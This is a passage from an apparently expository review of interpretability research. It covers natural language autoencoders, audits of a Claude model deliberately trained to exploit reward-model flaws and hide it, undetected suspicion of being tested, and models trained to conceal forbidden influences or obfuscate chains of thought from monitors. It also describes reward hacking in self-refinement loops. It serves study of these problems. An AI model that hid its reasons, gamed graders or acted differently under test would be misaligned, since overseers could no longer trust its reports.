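An unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, and it can't reconstruct activations from descriptions either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. But the NLA starts out imitating Claude's guesses, because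 Claude saw only the text and not the activations.

### Do the explanations become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tasks with known answers, such as classifying the text that the target model had read. Scores on all five rose along with FVE, though some gains were small. On classification, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83% to 86%, so most of that ability was already present after the warm start. A model given only the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show that the explanations improved during training but not that they reveal anything hidden.

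Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for knowledge that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This suggests that its activations held information it couldn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so an NLA has less to add for a model that strong.

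### Using NLAs to audit a model

Anthropic uses NLAs to look for problems before it releases a model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA explanations kept referring to Russian well before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples whose questions had been translated into English but whose answers had not, and they later found such examples.

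A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included a fictional Oxford paper about flaws in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit these flaws and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the motive. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, the rate was under 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

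In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its explanations may come partly from what it had already learned about the fictional paper rather than from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor looking for the motive, but it would make the text a less faithful description of a particular activation.

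The advantage also has limits. An NLA trained on a later layer did not reveal the motive, although it often mentioned individual biases. Agents that could search only the pretraining data found the fictional paper quickly, and an NLA did not help them. The researchers had also revised their automatic grader to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought it had undervalued such evidence. The change may have been right, but it favours agents with an NLA.

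### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

A model that suspects it is in a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. To detect suspicion that a model doesn't mention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each Opus 4.6 response and had a grader read the NLA explanation at each token. They flagged a response if any of the 50 explanations indicated that the model believed it was in a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test.

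Anthropic gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but under 1% for real conversations with Claude. These percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. If each explanation had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a response would be

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

False alarms can't generally be that common, because the same procedure flagged so few real conversations. They might be more common on benchmarks, though, because a verbalizer could comment on the format of an exam question even if the model suspects nothing. The researchers tried to make the grader ignore such comments, and its judgments matched theirs on 97% of 186 explanations.

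They also rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise. This is only moderate evidence, because the rewriting also makes the text look less like a test. Their steering experiment is more convincing. They calculated the difference in activations between a prompt that announces a test and one that doesn't, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations while the model answered the same questions. On all six evaluations in the main experiment, suspicion rose when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it, even where the model never mentioned a test.

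The measure can also miss suspicion. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, its output expressed suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because few of the 50 sampled tokens came from the relevant passage. Applying the NLA to every token would help, but it generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering more than roughly ten thousand tokens of a transcript is impractical.

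### Why false statements can earn a high reward

A false description can still point the reconstructor to the right activation. Similarly, a guest can find the right man at a party from the words "the man drinking champagne" even if his glass contains apple juice. Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise this as a general objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that successful reconstruction shows that a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not that the text describes it faithfully.

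The explanations contain many false details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The source reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell", but the explanation gives the real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reconstructor can still infer from them that the text has just stated somebody's real name.

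Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in the Opus 4.6 NLA, whose claims about a text's theme were right more often than its claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise readers to look for repeated themes rather than rely on single statements.

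They also deleted claims one at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, removing a true claim worsened it more than removing a false one, which suggests that the reward favours truth to some extent. But the results were noisy, and false claims related to the topic helped more than unrelated ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audits individual claims, likewise describes a case in which the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

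Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open-weight models, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects both rose as reconstruction improved. The table gives the share of unsupported or contradicted claims for Anthropic's released NLAs, for Lek and colleagues' repeated training, and for Flow-NLA, an alternative they propose.

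| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Repeated training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The figures include claims that the source merely doesn't support, so the share of false claims may be lower. The explanations are still informative, since a language model given those from the released NLAs could pick the source's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

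Lek and colleagues also show that the reward can ignore true information. If all activations have length 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2 × ‖average of the activations that fit the explanation‖.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The four directions average to zero, and the lowest possible error is 2. An explanation that correctly narrows the choice to east or west rules out half the possibilities, but those two directions also average to zero. The error therefore stays at 2, and the verbalizer gains nothing by giving the correct explanation.

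Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, the explanation "east or west" earns a reward because it rules out north. With this change, fewer claims were unsupported and the explanations were about as useful as before, as shown in the table. But most claims were still unsupported, and the new reward doesn't test whether claims are true either.

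### Adding a judge that checks the facts

Bazzani and Mossing added a second critic, a language model that compared each explanation with the text and with several continuations sampled from the target model, then rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they used this reward for only the last 50 steps of training, the share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they used it throughout training, the explanations became vague. For an announcement of a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA invented a Berkeley student organization and a club in Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward throughout called it an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is less likely to be wrong but also less informative.

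The judge also ignores claims about the model's inner state, which matter most to an auditor, because neither the text nor its continuations can confirm them. An NLA could therefore become more accurate about a document while its claims about the model's intentions remain as unreliable as before.

### Do the two models use a private code?

NLAs could develop a private code, as could the task model and simulator that Hase and colleagues trained together. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even though FVE increased.

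If an explanation carries its information in a code instead of its ordinary meaning, rewording it should ruin the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. Summarizing the explanations or removing their contradictions lowered FVE more, but those changes also remove information.

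*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found much the same on one released NLA. When another model reworded an explanation, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% as far from the target as it did when the explanation was replaced with one for a different activation. The evidence is therefore fairly good that current NLAs communicate in ordinary English. This doesn't show that the explanations are true, because a false explanation in ordinary English would also survive paraphrasing.

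Denamganaï therefore ran a second test, using the NLA's own reconstructor to compare explanations. In all 320 comparisons, an activation's own explanation gave a closer reconstruction than the explanation of some other activation. But when the alternative was a copy of the explanation with one claim changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", the original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time. Chance is 50% and the standard error is 6.7 points, so this result may be no better than chance.

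The test assumes the original explanation is true, which is doubtful. The NLA was built on Qwen2.5-7B, and Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for that model were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was already false, there is no reason to expect it to produce a better reconstruction than another false claim. The result still counts against using reconstruction to verify single claims, but the verbalizer may be partly responsible.

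### How much depends on the starting data?

Lek and colleagues cite a robustness experiment from July 2026 that changed the guesses Claude writes for the warm start. The experimenters trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code but only a fifth of the documents. In one version, every guess ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from all explanations within the first 100 of about 780 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

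In another version, Claude wrote guesses that were related to the text but false. Another Claude model then judged how many of the finished NLA's claims were true of the text.

| Starting data | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

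The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, but one makes about ten times as many true claims as the other, so FVE can't be used to tell which of two explanations to believe. Training also reduced the share of the ordinary NLA's claims that were true, which agrees with what Lek and colleagues later found on three models. Both studies used fairly small models, so the NLAs for Claude may behave differently.

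One possible reason is that a few correct words account for most of the score. Even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on the last 12 tokens of the source text, without any explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An explanation could therefore get most of its reward by identifying what the model has just read, even if it is wrong about everything else.

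Alternatively, the false claims may follow a pattern. If texts about cooking always led to claims about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to read "dogs" as a sign of cooking. That would be a private code in fluent English, and paraphrasing wouldn't expose it, because "hounds" would still indicate cooking.

### Why a description of an activation doesn't explain a decision

Even if an NLA described an activation perfectly, the description wouldn't show which information influenced the answer, because an activation can contain information that has no effect on it. In the stick example, the activation just before the answer might contain the stick, the word "empty-handed" and the verdict "contradiction". An explanation that mentioned all three would be accurate whether the model had compared the stick with the empty hands or had reacted to "empty-handed" alone.

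*Would this change your answer?* tests whether this matters in practice. (Three of its four researchers also worked on the original NLA paper.) In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min) and stated the wrong range of numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it stated the wrong range in only 1 of 30 responses.

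The researchers collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. Opus always saw the transcript. In one condition it could also request NLA explanations five times, for up to 32 tokens each time. The explanations did not improve its predictions for either target model, Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

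The explanations usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour. But they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that did change it. Opus had to guess the connection, and the explanations misled it about as often as they helped.

The paper also questions the case studies that made NLAs look useful for finding causes. Given only a description of each behaviour, Opus could guess the cause the NLA had suggested, including the faulty training data behind the Russian answers. The NLA's suggestions could still be right, but an auditor might have reached them with less effort by asking a language model.

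A test with planted hints gave a similar result. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 exam questions with a black square marking the correct option, followed by one where the square marked a wrong option. They collected wrong answers Qwen gave only because of the square and wrong answers it would have given without it, then asked Claude to tell them apart from the NLA explanations. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had measured only whether the explanations report that the square marks correct answers, which is a pattern in the text whether or not it influenced the model.

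Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, a better verbalizer wouldn't help.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA's explanation to change how Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to Opus 4.6's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

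In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 answered "42" without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation and steered the model with the resulting difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. This is evidence that the reward influenced the answer, and the unedited explanation alone could not have provided it. However, the behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

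## When does an explanation become more convincing but not more faithful?

A reward model is usually given a prompt and a language model's response, but not how the language model arrived at that response. If the prompt forbids something, the reward model can penalize a response that mentions doing it, but it can't detect a violation that the response leaves out. Training on these scores can teach a language model to write better-looking explanations that hide what led to its answers.

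### Rewards for hiding a forbidden source

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two tasks that create this temptation. In "Math Book", Llama 3.1 8B must solve an algebra problem and explain its steps. The prompt also contains a small book of problems that includes the solution to this one, and the instruction "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." In "BiasQA", the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about someone such as a toolmaker, and is instructed not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

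The researchers test whether the model uses the forbidden information by replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Even before further training, Llama's accuracy on the algebra problems was 18.1 percentage points higher when the solution was available, but the share of responses in which it acknowledged using the solution differed by only 1.6 points.

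Without the instruction, a reward model with 27 billion parameters gave correct responses high scores whether or not they acknowledged using the book. With the instruction, it gave lower scores to correct responses that acknowledged using the book, but still gave high scores to those that didn't.

This preference matters even without training. When the reward model picked the best of 16 responses, accuracy on Math Book rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgements fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But the gaps that Ferreira and colleagues report imply that picking the best response also raised the accuracy of a model without access to the solution, from about 56% to 79%, so most of the improvement doesn't come from using the solution more.

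BiasQA gives clearer evidence. Stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the gap between prompts with and without the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Acknowledgements rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

### Informing the reward model about the real influence

Ferreira and colleagues use the same comparison to reveal the problem and to address it. The model answers the question with and without the forbidden information. In the simple version, if the answers differ, a program adds a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the response given with that information, before the reward model scores it. The strict version also requires that the forbidden information led to the correct or stereotypical answer.

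The researchers tested both versions with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two responses more probable and the worse one less probable. For each question, the reward model ranked ten responses, and the top and bottom ones formed the training pair. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the model gives the correct or stereotypical answer only when the forbidden information is present, and the explanation doesn't acknowledge it. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations when the researchers took the majority answer from 16 responses.

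| Task and reward model | Before training | Ordinary reward | Simple remedy | Strict remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, 8 billion parameters | 27.2% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Math Book, 27 billion parameters | 27.2% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| BiasQA, 8 billion parameters | 14.1% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| BiasQA, 27 billion parameters | 14.1% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 11.7% |

Ordinary training increased unfaithfulness in three of the four cases and reduced it in the fourth, so the harm depends on what the particular reward model scores highly. The remedy worked well on BiasQA but made little difference on Math Book, where every trained model remained less faithful than the untrained one.

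When the larger reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the strict version removed 41% of the advantage that the forbidden information gave on Math Book and 71% on BiasQA. The simple version removed 9% and 32%, respectively. (The paper's text attributes both pairs of figures to the strict version, apparently by mistake.) Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the reward model's input must show which responses used the information.

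Some of the unfaithful cases are probably noise. When the model gave only its most probable response to each algebra problem, its rate of unfaithful cases before training was 24.8%, but having the solution raised accuracy by only 18.1 points. At least 6.7% of the answers must therefore have been right only without the solution, presumably because any change to the prompt can alter an uncertain answer.

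The remedy removes the advantage of hiding the influence, but it doesn't directly reward honesty. The program adds the same sentence whether or not the response already contains an admission, so a response that used the solution scores badly either way, and the model does best by not using it. Acknowledgements usually became more common, but some of the improvement may come from models breaking the rule less often rather than disclosing it more.

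The method also requires knowing in advance what a model might misuse and how to remove it from the question. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge this as a central difficulty.

### Critics that overrate successive drafts

A refinement loop can go wrong in a similar way without any change to the model's weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), the same model wrote and judged college application essays over five rounds. Human annotators graded the essays using the same written criteria. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but less severely.

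The conversation between author and judge seems to have caused much of the score inflation. When GPT-3.5 graded each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between its scores and the human ones was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when one saw more than the other. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way.

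In the experiment, which used essays, human judges found that only grammar and punctuation kept improving through every round of revision. Depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or got worse. Refined explanations may follow the same pattern, with later rounds improving the writing after the content has stopped improving.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how much models favour their own text:

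self-bias = average of (model's score for its own text − true score).

Six models translated sentences, then criticized and revised their translations for up to ten rounds. For most translations, an automatic comparison with a human translation stood in for the true score. The bias grew over the rounds in every model, and also on tasks in mathematics and constrained writing.

A sentence in Yoruba, a West African language, described mice that used to have diabetes but no longer do. GPT-4's translation described rats that had developed diabetes. GPT-4 revised the translation twice, changing "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but kept the reversed meaning. On a scale where 0 is perfect, GPT-4 scored its three versions −11, −10 and 0, while humans scored them −11, −12 and −11.

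The loop accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. It therefore kept real improvements but also revisions the model had overrated, which helps explain why the bias grew. Meanwhile, an automatic measure of fluency and understandability rose steadily, although translation quality did not.

Better criticism helped. When an outside critic marked the location and severity of the errors, GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice, and human raters' score for the translation rose from −11 to −1. But that critic could see a human translation, whereas a critic of explanations has no reference text that gives the model's own reasons.

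Both studies used models that are now obsolete, and both found less inflation in larger ones. But optimizing an imperfect score still causes problems. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly revise code to improve an easily computed performance measure. On KernelBench, which involves code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimizations improved the measure without improving the real task. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. These agents get feedback from running the code, so bias towards their own writing can't fully explain the results.

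A critic can take similar shortcuts when judging refined explanations. For example, a longer explanation may seem more thorough, so Wang and Atanasova checked whether length alone could account for SR-NLE's gains.

### The right information behind the wrong words

Looking inside the model doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models to describe code. Each model writes an explanation in ordinary language, followed by short structured claims about properties such as running time. A program supplies the correct claims.

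During training, a simple classifier also reads the model's internal states at the words of the explanation and tries to predict what the program will conclude. Training reduces a combined loss:

loss = text loss + a × claim loss + b × classifier loss,

where a and b set how much the last two terms count. The classifier term pushes the model to carry the correct information while it processes its explanation.

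The training succeeded by this measure. On 12 kinds of claims, a score for how well the internal states predicted the program's conclusions reached 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without the classifier term. But the explanations were often wrong. Given a sorting algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, a model got the structured claims right but gave the explanation "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", with a running time that grows in proportion to the length. In the reviewed examples, the explanations gave the right running time about 18% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

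The training data partly explain this failure. Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge that they deliberately paired code with mismatched explanations, so the models learned to write explanations that didn't match the code. That may also be why the explanations did worse than chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that this kind of training would harm a model that had learned from good explanations.

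The classifier couldn't correct the text. Increasing the weight b on its loss from 1 to 10,000 made no difference to the explanations. The classifier had become perfect within the first pass through the data, so its loss was close to zero even when multiplied by 10,000. That loss also never directly favoured one word over another. A pretrained model did no better than an untrained one of the same design, so a lack of general language ability wasn't the cause.

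A further problem for tests of dependence is that an answer can depend on what a model computes while it processes its explanation, even if the words misdescribe that computation. The evidence comes from a simpler artificial task, in which the researchers replaced the internal states at the words of an explanation with states from another example. This changed the structured claim in 73% to 89% of cases in models trained with the classifier, compared with 31% in a model trained without it.

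Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that training needs to reward the words themselves, using a program to check them. This would probably make the descriptions of the code more accurate. But an accurate description of the code may not faithfully explain why the model made its claims, just as a valid proof may not be the argument the model used.

### A facial cue that stays in the text after its removal

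Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, studied a system that recognizes emotions in photographs of faces. It first estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, the activity of each "action unit", a basic facial movement such as raising the cheeks or pulling up the corners of the mouth. One component predicts the emotion from these numbers, and a small language model turns the numbers into a sentence that names the relevant units.

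This design makes faithfulness easy to test. The researchers set one unit's activation to zero, as if the movement had disappeared, and generate the explanation again. A language model that had learned to name the active units stopped mentioning that unit in only 6% of cases. According to Huynh and colleagues, it relied on which units usually occur together and with which emotion, rather than on the activations. Its explanation of a typical smile would therefore often be right, giving readers no reason to doubt it.

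The researchers then constrained the language model. Before it chooses each word, the system adds an adjustment to the score of every unit's name:

adjustment = β × min(activation − 0.5, 0),

where β is a large positive number. A unit with an activation of 0.9 gets no adjustment. A unit with an activation of zero gets −0.5β, which makes its name very unlikely to appear.

With this constraint, removing a relevant unit made its name disappear from the text in 62% of tests. Removing an irrelevant unit left the names of the relevant ones in place in 64%. One reason the rates aren't higher is that a name can disappear only if the text originally contained it.

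For comparison, Huynh and colleagues gave an ordinary language model a written list of the active units, then removed one unit at a time and checked whether the model's prediction of the emotion changed when it should. The model scored 57% for relevant units and 72% for irrelevant ones. As the researchers acknowledge, a model can therefore reach a similar level of consistency without a special mechanism. The scores don't show which system is more faithful, because the test concerns the prediction rather than the wording of the explanation.

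The constraint also doesn't guarantee that a unit influenced the prediction, because it depends only on whether the unit is active. Huynh and colleagues address influence separately, by training the predictor to rely on the units that a diagram links to each emotion. The result depends on the quality of the diagram. When they scrambled it, the predictor learned to follow the scrambled version.

With a diagram learned from noisy labels, the predictor's agreement with the diagram reached 84%, but only 24% of the units the predictor relied on were active in the face. With a diagram based on established descriptions of emotions, that share was 59%. An explanation that lists the wrong units may still be faithful if the system used them, but a reader who sees only the high agreement score could mistake the explanation for an accurate description of the face.

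### Should developers reward a model's reasoning text?

Ananthula and Kumarappan want training to reward the words of an explanation. Some AI developers avoid doing this with chains of thought because they monitor them for misbehaviour. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, OpenAI showed in 2025 that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can produce chains of thought in which the monitor no longer detects bad behaviour. To prevent this, OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that see the model's output but not its reasoning.

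Attempts to keep graders from seeing a model's chain of thought can fail. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examines OpenAI's account of accidentally giving graders access to chains of thought in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood mostly agrees with its analysis. Deliberate and sustained training on chains of thought could still have a larger effect.

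Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that rewarding only the output can still affect the reasoning. First, a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. Second, because each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces both. The paper proposes a mitigation for each problem.

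OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* is somewhat reassuring, because a model that can't easily shape its reasoning text is less able to hide its reasoning from a monitor. But a model might still learn to shape that text through training, even if it can't do so when asked.

The argument for training models directly to disclose what influenced their answers starts with how much they omit without that training. Before Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), a monitor reading gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought on SNLI missed most of the answers that a planted cue had swayed, but after CST it caught most of them. A chain of thought that omits most such influences is of limited use to a monitor, so leaving it untrained preserves little. CST can also give its highest reward to a chain that admits to following a cue, so it doesn't simply reward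 chains for looking safe.

A simple calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a model uses a forbidden solution and gets a reward of 1 for the correct answer. It gets another 1 if its explanation agrees with a test that removes the solution and checks whether the answer changes. The test detects the influence with probability q, and a grader deducts p from any response that admits to using the solution. On average,

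reward for admitting = 1 + q − p,

reward for hiding = 1 + (1 − q) = 2 − q.

Admitting therefore pays better only if

q > (1 + p) / 2.

With no deduction and a test that works 90% of the time, admitting earns 1.9 and hiding earns 1.1. With a deduction of 1, admitting earns 0.9, so hiding earns more even with the same test. Without the test and its bonus, admitting earns 1 − p, where p is the deduction, and hiding earns 1, so hiding earns more whenever there is a deduction. This last case resembles the ordinary reward in Math Book and training against a monitor that reads the reasoning.

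Rewarding disclosure can work if the reward is based on a reliable test of what influenced the answer, and if the model loses little reward elsewhere in training for admitting an influence. The second condition may be hard to meet because developers also want models to stop misbehaving. They could penalize the model for using the forbidden solution whether or not it admits doing so, as Ferreira and colleagues' remedy does, but this also requires a test that detects when the model used it.

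The test also has to cover the influences that matter. For any influence it misses, q is zero and the model scores higher by not disclosing it. A user who has seen the model disclose that it followed a professor's opinion might wrongly assume there were no other influences when it mentions none. CST's poor results with cues against an option suggest that disclosing one kind of influence doesn't reliably carry over to other kinds.

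Training a model on one measure of faithfulness does not guarantee improvement on others either. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small open-weight models on chains of thought that scored well on one measure, then tested them on others. Four of the measures alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing its beginning or replacing it with filler such as dots. Training on one of these four improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on a set of science questions and 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions. About 36 of 72 would have improved by chance if training on one measure did not affect the others.

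Improvements from training on a different kind of measure carried over better to other measures. This one checks whether the answer changes after the model is made to unlearn the knowledge behind each reasoning step. Training on it improved scores on the measures that leave the model's weights unchanged in 24 of 30 comparisons on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions, so Sun and colleagues consider it the more reliable target. But these measures mostly test whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning, and the study didn't test planted cues, so it doesn't show whether the trained models disclose more of what influenced them.

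Anyone who trains a model to disclose what influenced its answers would need to test it with influences and measures not used in training, and also check for gaming, as Cheah and colleagues did. OpenAI has released datasets and code for evaluating how useful chains of thought are to a monitor, which other developers could run before and after such training.

Developers could also apply the two approaches to different texts. They could train the explanation that follows the answer, as Cheah and colleagues did, and keep graders away from the chain of thought. The chain of thought could then serve as a check on the explanation, though only a partly independent one, because rewards for one text can change the other. Rewarding accurate disclosure in the explanation might make the chain of thought more informative too. But rewarding explanations that merely look honest could make both texts misleading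 in the same way, and comparing them would no longer reveal the problem.
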